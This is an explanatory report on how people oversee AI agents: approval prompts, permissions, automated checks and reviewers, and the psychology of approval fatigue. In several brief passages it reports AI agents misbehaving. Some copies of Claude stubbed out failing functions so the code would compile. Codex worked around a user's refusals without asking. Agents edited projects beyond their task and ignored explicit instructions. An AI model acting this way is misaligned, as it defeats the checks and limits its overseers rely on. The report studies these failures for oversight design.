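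Sumner also closely supervised a great deal of work during the run, rather than making four or five decisions and otherwise leaving the agents alone. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, and when he found a problem he usually had Claude change the process instead of correcting the code by hand. For instance, about two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the project began to disrupt each other's unsaved work with Git commands, so Sumner had Claude forbid those commands and restart the job.

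GitHub spread its decisions out more. Its engineers used Copilot to move the software that runs the Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the migration took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated testing and human review, and GitHub kept shipping releases throughout.

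Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens. That leaves out the reviewing. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative to rewriting Bun was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug. In both cases, the most important decision people made may have been to attempt the project.

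In one of the mathematical projects, Anthropic wanted a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. The formal version spells out every step in a language called Lean so that a computer can check it. Dozens of agents wrote it between 7 and 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

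In its September announcement of the proof, Anthropic reports that human mathematical input was limited to occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The most important intervention seems to have been organisational. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and the work succeeded after people moved it to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, so people and agents can work on different parts in parallel.

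A later experiment removed both the platform and the researcher's steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, organising themselves through a shared database under one lead agent. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

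Nobody made mathematical decisions during this run, but people had already outlined part of the proof. The 60 statements given to the agents were the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones. The agents also received 47 lemmas, or smaller results, that the August run had already proved. Martin calls it a "toy experiment". It shows agents completing a partly outlined proof, which is easier than finding one from scratch.

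Axiom Math, an AI company, took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and the original proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and publish the initial blueprint that Axiom gave the agents.

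The plan for this project was partly wrong. Cureton and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for a theorem that the classification depends on. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, the AI found the flaw while checking the argument line by line. Axiom then worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a new theorem to close the gap. A blueprint can settle many decisions in advance, but people may have to revisit them when the agents find that a step does not hold.

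### How far automatic checks replaced human review

Lean came close to replacing human review of the proofs. It checks every logical step, so nobody had to read the 13 million lines that the August run produced. But it cannot determine whether the agents proved the theorem people intended, because if a definition is slightly wrong, Lean will still accept a valid proof of the resulting claim.

Anthropic therefore used a second program to compare the theorem's statement with the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. It also sent the proof to Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who confirmed that it assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Buzzard is a useful outside judge because he holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. He thinks the result tells us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by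 hand says Claude did it*.

Before people can rely on Lean to check a proof, they have to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem they mean. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state. The classification of finite simple groups takes more checking because its statement needs definitions for several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

A test suite is a weaker substitute because it only detects the failures that its tests cover. Bun's was unusually good. It contained more than a million assertions, or individual checks of the program's behavior, and because it was in TypeScript, the same tests worked on the old version and the new. By the time Sumner merged the rewrite, every test passed on all six platforms. Even so, the rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, all of which the team has since fixed.

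Some of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, the original program updated a record inside an assertion. Zig runs that code in every build, but Rust removes the equivalent assertion from release builds, so the update happened only in the debug build. Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

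Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, some copies of Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which the compiler accepts. Sumner also noticed suspiciously long comments justifying workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject any change that needed a paragraph of explanation. Before merging, he checked by hand that the tests were running and that none had been skipped.

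Sumner used AI reviewers alongside the tests. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They were told to assume the code was wrong and could not see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. They caught serious memory errors in code that had compiled cleanly. As part of his own review, Sumner checked that these reviewers were finding real discrepancies and read a lot of the old and new code side by side. He then merged the rewrite but held back the official release because he was not yet confident enough in it.

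In GitHub's project, automated tests probably also did much of the checking. If all of the new code arrived through the 128 pull requests, each contained more than 6,000 lines on average. A person can look over a change of that size and ask questions about it, but few could read it all closely.

### Work that has no automatic check

According to Pan and colleagues, coding is a rare case in which a compiler and a test suite give an agent quick feedback. Most of the agents they studied lacked such feedback. The team behind an AI insurance agent, for example, learns of an error only when a patient's approval comes late or someone loses money. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluate deployed agents, 74 per cent relied on people to check the output. Only one interview case, in infrastructure maintenance, involved an agent that could explore freely. It worked in a sandbox,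 and its changes had to pass automated tests before they reached live systems.

Software can enforce some limits on work with physical equipment even if it can't judge the result. *HERA* (2026) presents an agent that measures quantum devices in a laboratory. In its supervised mode, the agent writes each measurement step and a human operator runs it. Before the agent can run its own steps, the operator has to run the safety setup and type an agreed phrase. The agent then checks the equipment against a list, such as whether the magnet is at zero field, and begins autonomous work only if every item passes.

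Before the hardware moves, the software rejects any setting outside the device's limits, which the agent may never change. Some operations need the operator's consent, and others are forbidden. If the agent has any safety concern, it stops and returns to supervised mode until the operator grants autonomy again. These rules protect the equipment, but a measurement within the limits can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the device.

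*MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for research in computational materials science, offers a way to estimate which human decisions will last. It divides the total number of human interventions, *H*, into two parts:

*H* = *H*<sub>cap</sub> + *H*<sub>run</sub>

*H*<sub>cap</sub> is the number of technical corrections that people make once and then write into the agent's standing instructions, such as a rule against stopping other users' programs on a shared machine. *H*<sub>run</sub> is the number of decisions that recur in every project. In a case study on alloys, people set the research objective, steered the goal at a few strategic decision points, and decided when to stop. Over *N* similar projects, the average number of interventions per project would be *H*<sub>cap</sub>/*N* + *H*<sub>run</sub>, which approaches *H*<sub>run</sub> as *N* grows.

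The calculation assumes that old corrections still apply to new projects and that new projects do not bring new kinds of problems. Sumner's ban on certain Git commands would probably carry over to another rewrite, but much of his guide to translating Zig would be useless for a project in another language. Deciding when to stop also depends on having a way to check the work. Sumner's agents could work until every test passed, but an open research question has no equivalent test, so a person has to judge whether the evidence is good enough or another round of calculations is worth running.

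## Approving a plan, an action or a finished result

When automatic checks can't establish whether an agent's work is right, a person has to review it. They can approve a plan before the agent carries it out, a single action before it runs, or the finished result. How many mistakes they can catch depends partly on what the harness shows them. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, an action request may be one line of code, and a finished result can run to thousands of lines.

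### What makes up a single request

Wang and colleagues compare approval requests along six dimensions. The table lists the main designs they found in products, research prototypes and security plugins.

| Dimension | Designs in use or proposed |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command or call; a batch of related actions; a plan; a file change; a wider permission |
| Granularity | Per command, per tool, per plan or per session, or adjusted to the risk |
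| Trigger | Every action; leaving the sandbox; a dangerous-looking command; high estimated risk; the user's own rules; low confidence on the agent's part |
| Answers offered | Yes or no; yes and remember; edit the action first; approve with comments |
| Relief from repeated prompts | Remembered approvals; a sandbox; session-wide permission; one plan instead of many steps; screening by risk |
| Information shown | A bare question; the raw command; the command with its risk explained; a diff; a plan; a summary that expands |

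Suppose an agent tries to run a setup script with `python3 setup.py` before testing a project. In Manual mode, Claude Code would normally request approval first because this is a shell command. Codex under its "on-request" policy would request approval only if the script needed to go beyond the sandbox. A tool that checks the text of commands for dangerous patterns would probably let it run without approval.

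What triggers a request for approval can differ even within one company's product. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set permissions for the browser at all. They conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or automated reviewers that users can barely inspect or control.

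Developers' preferences about when an agent should ask for approval are hard to turn into automatic triggers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 65 per cent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. Software can easily recognise a protected folder, but recognising an ambiguous instruction takes judgment, and an agent that has misread the instruction may not notice any ambiguity.

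Approval prompts vary widely in how much information they give. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's connections to outside services and the agent Manus by default ask whether to allow an action but give no context. Claude Code shows the raw command, or a diff for file edits. Prompts about plans and file changes show the most information, while the much more common prompts about single commands usually show one line of text.

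The available answers also limit what a person can express. A developer might be happy for setup.py to run on a copy of the project but not on the original. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", they have to accept more risk than they want or stop the work. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person edit the action before approving it.

### How far and how long a "yes" reaches

A user's approval can cover one command, similar commands for the rest of the session, or similar commands from then on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt that appeared after a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex proposed a short shell script, and one of the answers it offered was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Since `sed -i` edits files in place, a user who picks that answer also approves edits that the agent has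 not yet proposed, possibly to quite different files.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, a program that runs whatever code the agent gives it, and Anthropic considers this essentially the same as allowing any command. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had in effect allowed any command. A developer with a Python rule would not see the request to run setup.py.

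Anthropic reported that 62 per cent of users had ever turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. It published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. But the figures count settings and clicks, which are less open to interpretation than a judgment about safety. Auto mode suspends the broadest permission rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

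Standing permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues report that users rarely narrow a permission after widening it, even where the product lets them, and that few products show how far permissions have grown during a session.

Not all these approvals reflect considered preferences. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. In the survey, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn against using repeated approvals to predict what a user wants, because people also click "allow" when they are tired or have a deadline.

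A permission can also allow more than the task needs. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects too. Its permissions allowed this, so checking permissions alone would not have caught the problem.

### What the agent does after a "no"

A rejection stops the pending action, but the agent still has its goal and will often look for another way to reach it. That can be what the user wants, for example if the agent finds a way to finish without reading a file of passwords. But one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and after a while Codex stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner felt that Codex had worked around the refusals, and could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

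Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing an action and refusing a whole approach. "Do not read my password file" leaves the agent free to get the password some other way, while "do not do anything that needs my password" does not. Clicking a "no" button doesn't show which kind of refusal the user means. The user can state the broader limit in a written reason, but the agent might not follow it. Zhong and colleagues, who studied reports of agents damaging or leaking files, found 56 in which an agent did not follow the user's explicit instructions. In some, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working text when it shortened a long session. A user who wants a refusal to last therefore needs the harness or the sandbox to enforce it.

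### Why some requests are impossible to judge

Even an attentive user can judge only what the prompt shows, and it may show a command without its effects on the computer. The prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Similarly, an ordinary command that builds a program from its source code could also copy the developer's login keys if one of the libraries the program depends on is malicious. Longer commands are not necessarily clearer. In the script that Codex proposed for replacing one word, the user had to find the edit between an error check and a search.

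Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to either. Problems with user review were among the causes in 105 reports. The user had auto-approved the agent's actions in 80 of them and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both.

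The model was a cause in 168 reports and the harness in 218, so human review was the least common of the three causes. But people report the failures they notice and have little reason to write about a prompt that worked, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often approval prevents harm or to judge whether auto-approve is riskier than bad prompts. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and then reviewed the agent's labels.

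Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent prompts with little useful information make people approve everything. If so, uninformative prompts may also have led to some of the 80 auto-approved cases.

YoloFS is a filesystem that asks the user to approve fewer of an agent's actions. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS holds the change in a staging area. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. Since nobody can undo the leak of a secret, YoloFS also asks before the agent opens a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file and says whether the agent wants to read or write it. If a malicious library tried to read a login key while the agent was building a program, the user would see a request to read the key, which is much easier to judge than a request to build the program.

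Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agents noticed the damage after seeing what their commands had done, and undid it. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agents to fit the goal, so the user had to spot them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99 per cent) and interrupted the user less. YoloFS only covers files, so it cannot undo effects on outside systems.

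Salerno and colleagues suggest a simpler improvement, that prompts state whether an action can be undone and how. This would help users decide which requests deserve their time. Even with a clear prompt, though, what runs may differ from what the user approved.

### Why users reject more plans than actions

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic takes the low rejection rate for permission requests as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. Users may give plans more thought, which could explain the difference.

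However, the rates alone do not show how carefully anyone read either kind of request. If nearly all action requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them. Plans may be rejected more often because they are wrong more often, or because the developer sees a plan and realises that they want something else. Some rejections may only be requests for a revision.

Wu and colleagues' survey gives another reason to expect the difference. The developers' most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent), or had changed more than they asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent chose risky or destructive commands. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding or a poor approach at once, whereas a single command rarely does, so users may reject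 more plans.

To compare directly how closely people review plans and action requests, researchers would have to plant equally serious flaws in both and count how many flaws people catch in each. Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous commands only in action requests.

There is still a good case for spending time on plans. Mistakes tend to enter early. In the 95 failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), they entered at a median of 18 per cent of the way through. A developer who corrects a plan can also prevent many bad actions with one decision. But plans leave out detail. A step might read "set up the project" without mentioning setup.py or what that script does, so a person who approves the plan has not judged the script.

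### Careful code reviewers also approve actions without a close look

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, those who carefully checked an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

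The survey covered seven types of action. Respondents were least likely to say they often skipped close review of requests to read secrets or other sensitive files (21 per cent), and most likely to say so of requests to use the internet, outside services or connected tools (36 per cent). The 61 per cent includes people who said they often skipped close review for only one of the seven types, so most of these developers may be careful about most actions. The answers are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample.

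Code review and action approval catch different problems. If setup.py copies a password to another computer, the finished code may look perfect, so someone who only reads that code will not discover the copying. Only 20 per cent of the respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but cautious developers may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize actions.

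Developers who were aware of risks reported less careful review. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did. People who gave their agents more autonomy reported approving more actions without close review too, and were no more likely to use safeguards.

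In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about 48 per cent of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. Many looked at one element, such as the file name. Most (77 per cent) said they took more care when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when the request was unexpected.

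Nearly all respondents (98 per cent) were more willing to allow an action that only reads. Reading does not damage files, but a secret can leak as soon as an agent reads it. Although 62 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, that is difficult to stick to when the prompt does not show which files a command will open.

### Finished work that looks right

At the end of a task, a person can in principle check everything, since the work is complete and can be run. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. In the study, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect in the remaining two, which broke a less obvious requirement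 but passed the checks. Participants could read, edit and run the code, question the agent and reread the requirements. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for the code they had left broken as for the code they had fixed, so a manager would have learned very little by asking these programmers whether they were sure.

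Time was a better indicator of whether participants fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the gap does not prove that a longer look would have revealed the defect. Skill in Python also seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

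Visible failures may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and over the whole study participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. They improved more clearly between the two halves of the study, from 28 to 51 per cent, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice may explain part of that improvement.

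The participants worked on single functions to someone else's specification. Developers know more about what they want from their own projects, but the changes they review can be far larger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55 per cent found it difficult to review changes that were large or spanned many files, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

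Reviewers might do better if software pointed them to the decisions most worth checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how well AI models can find such decisions. In some examples, a program contains a change that the existing tests miss, such as a scoring rule that now accepts similar answers when the specification requires exact ones. In others, the model reads the record of a real coding session up to the point where the user objected, and must identify the decision that led to the objection.

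Sun and colleagues also developed software that organises the record of a coding session into units linking what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported, with references to the original text. The software uses fixed rules for this step, not a language model. A model then uses the organised record to pick out decisions for the user to verify.

The eight models tested did better with the organised evidence in most comparisons. On the programs with hidden changes, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1. The gain was smaller on real sessions, where the same model cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61 per cent of sessions, up from 55 per cent. Longer sessions were harder. Three models working from the raw record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67 per cent of the shortest third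 of sessions and 42 per cent of the longest third.

The researchers also connected the method to Codex for five research tasks. In one, an apparent improvement in a model's score came from test material that had leaked into its training data. In another, a check of whether an online service was working had only reused an old response. Codex told the user about these problems only when it had the review system.

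Five cases are too few to show how often the method would help, and the main experiments tested AI models as reviewers. Human reviewers would still have to interpret the evidence they received. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, some participants had evidence of a silent defect and misread it.

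## Why people approve dangerous requests

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command when an agent asks to run it. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for it. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

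Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) stopped the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue probably explains some of that decline. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue within the session also doesn't explain most of the failures, because about 83 per cent of testers would still have approved the command if all of them had done as well as those who met it early.

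### How far the experiment applies to real work

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31 per cent of practitioners said they were more careful about permission requests at work than on personal projects, and 82 per cent were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Testers who approved a dangerous command may likewise have been less careful because the stakes were low. Someone looking after a company's live database would probably catch more dangerous commands, though we can't tell from the experiment how many more.

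Other features of the design may have made the testers look better than ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. Many real requests, such as the one to run setup.py, are harder to judge.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that false alarm rate, readers cannot tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or were just reluctant to say no. Training might help people recognise danger but do little to make them less reluctant to refuse.

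Anthropic also sells the alternative to human approval, which is little reason to doubt the count of approvals but more reason to question the choice of testers and setting. The experiment is good evidence that people working through prompts with little at stake miss most dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about how a careful engineer with a lot at stake would do. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

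### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

In real use, people approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 per cent, and the post that reported the experiment put it at 97 per cent.

A rate that high does not prove that people approve by reflex, and a short calculation shows why. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous requests that a person refuses, and *f* the person's false alarm rate. Then:

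approval rate = 1 − [*d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *f*]

A reviewer who catches every dangerous request and one who misses most of them can have approval rates less than one percentage point apart. Suppose that one request in a hundred is dangerous and that both reviewers refuse 2 per cent of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want the agent to do something else. The first reviewer approves 97.0 per cent of all requests. If the second catches only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, that reviewer approves 97.9 per cent.

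Dangerous requests may be rarer than that. To test its automated reviewer on real cases, Anthropic looked for sessions in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee had authorised, and collected only 52 examples. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent may mean that users became less careful, or that Claude started making more sensible requests.

More direct evidence shows that harmful actions get past people in real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the model found an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Flagged sessions are not typical, so this isn't the rate for ordinary work.

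Research on other kinds of warning and monitoring suggests four reasons people let dangerous requests through. These reasons lead to different predictions about what will happen as agents ask less often.

### Repeated warnings lose people's attention

People respond less strongly to something they meet repeatedly, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain imaging to follow people's responses to computer security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures.

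A weaker brain response does not necessarily change behaviour, so a later study measured both. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined brain imaging and eye tracking with a three-week field experiment, during which people became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings. Attention can fade much faster. According to the review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, one study found that people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about 2 seconds after three exposures.

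The effect has held up well, although much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern across a five-day working week. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) examined the effect in another brain-imaging study, *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*.

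If habituation is the main problem, fewer requests should help, though perhaps less than hoped. The three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* showed that habituation to ordinary notifications spreads to security warnings, even though people can consciously tell the two apart. A developer who sees one agent request a day may still dismiss it if it looks like the other dialog boxes they routinely close. Habits from earlier work could also explain why Anthropic's testers did badly from the start of their sessions.

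### Doctors override most drug alerts

Hospital software interrupts doctors much as agents interrupt developers. When a doctor prescribes a drug that might interact with another, the software shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts. Override rates are as ambiguous as approval rates, since a doctor may know about the interaction and have good reason to accept it.

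*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined what drives the overrides, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians from 2010 to 2013. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder in a patient's visit, and a further 10 per cent less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

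Clinicians also did not become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over the months, contrary to what simple habituation would predict. They seem to have reacted more to clutter than to the passage of time. The study was observational and covered one group of clinicians, so other differences between visits may explain part of the pattern. High override rates, however, occur in many hospitals.

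For agents, this suggests that the number of requests within a task matters, and that a harness should avoid repeating them. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. Developers could reduce these interruptions without judging which requests are dangerous.

### People miss what they rarely find

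People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists and airport screeners, for example, look for things that are almost never there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory experiment, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

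*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into an urban hospital's routine screening, which raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, in which half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

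Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such misses. A person may be worse at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, or may demand more evidence before calling something dangerous. If *H* is the share of dangerous cases a person reports and *F* is the false alarm rate, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the person tells the cases apart. The criterion, *c*, measures reluctance to report.

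The radiologists' false alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory. Their criterion was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which means they were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic, where it was rare. Their sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.37 against 1.79. But rarity was not the only difference between the settings. In the laboratory, the readings had no consequences for patients and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

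The shift in reluctance is well replicated. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a standardised effect of 1.80), and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, so journals may have favoured striking results, and the true shift may be smaller. One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy.

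Nearly all this research is about searching images, but reading an approval prompt is closer to sorting items one at a time. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments in which people grew more reluctant to report rare items only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. Without that feedback, some began to count more things as targets. A developer gets a form of feedback whenever an approved command works and nothing bad follows, so the same reluctance seems likely to apply to approval prompts. This is an inference from related research, but an experiment could test it directly by varying how often an agent's requests are dangerous.

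### Reliable automation gets little scrutiny

People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it closely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 40 people run a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the software missed.

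The effect disappeared when watching for malfunctions was the participants' only task. Complacency seems to arise when people have something else to do, which is usually why they delegated the work. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

Users of AI agents also describe letting their attention lapse. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said that "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless", and another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. A third had paid little attention until the AI cited an article that did not exist. Several did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

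Staying attentive is also hard work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. One developer wrote that switching from writing code to reviewing it had changed how fatigue felt over a long week.

If complacency is an important cause, replacing most approvals with an automated reviewer could reduce the number of requests a person has to answer but make them more complacent. They would be relying on a second automated system that is usually right, and they would have less reason to watch what the agent does between requests.

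### Whether fewer requests would mean fewer mistakes

Less repetition and less clutter should make people more attentive to each request. The effect of rarity depends on which requests disappear.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. If the harness asks a person about every tenth request, the person sees 100 requests, of which one is dangerous on average. That proportion is the same as before, and the other nine dangerous requests go ahead without review. If the harness instead approves 95 per cent of the harmless requests itself, along with 2 of the dangerous ones by mistake, the person sees about 58 requests, of which 8 are dangerous. That is about one in seven, and research on rare targets suggests that the person will be more willing to object when dangerous requests are more common.

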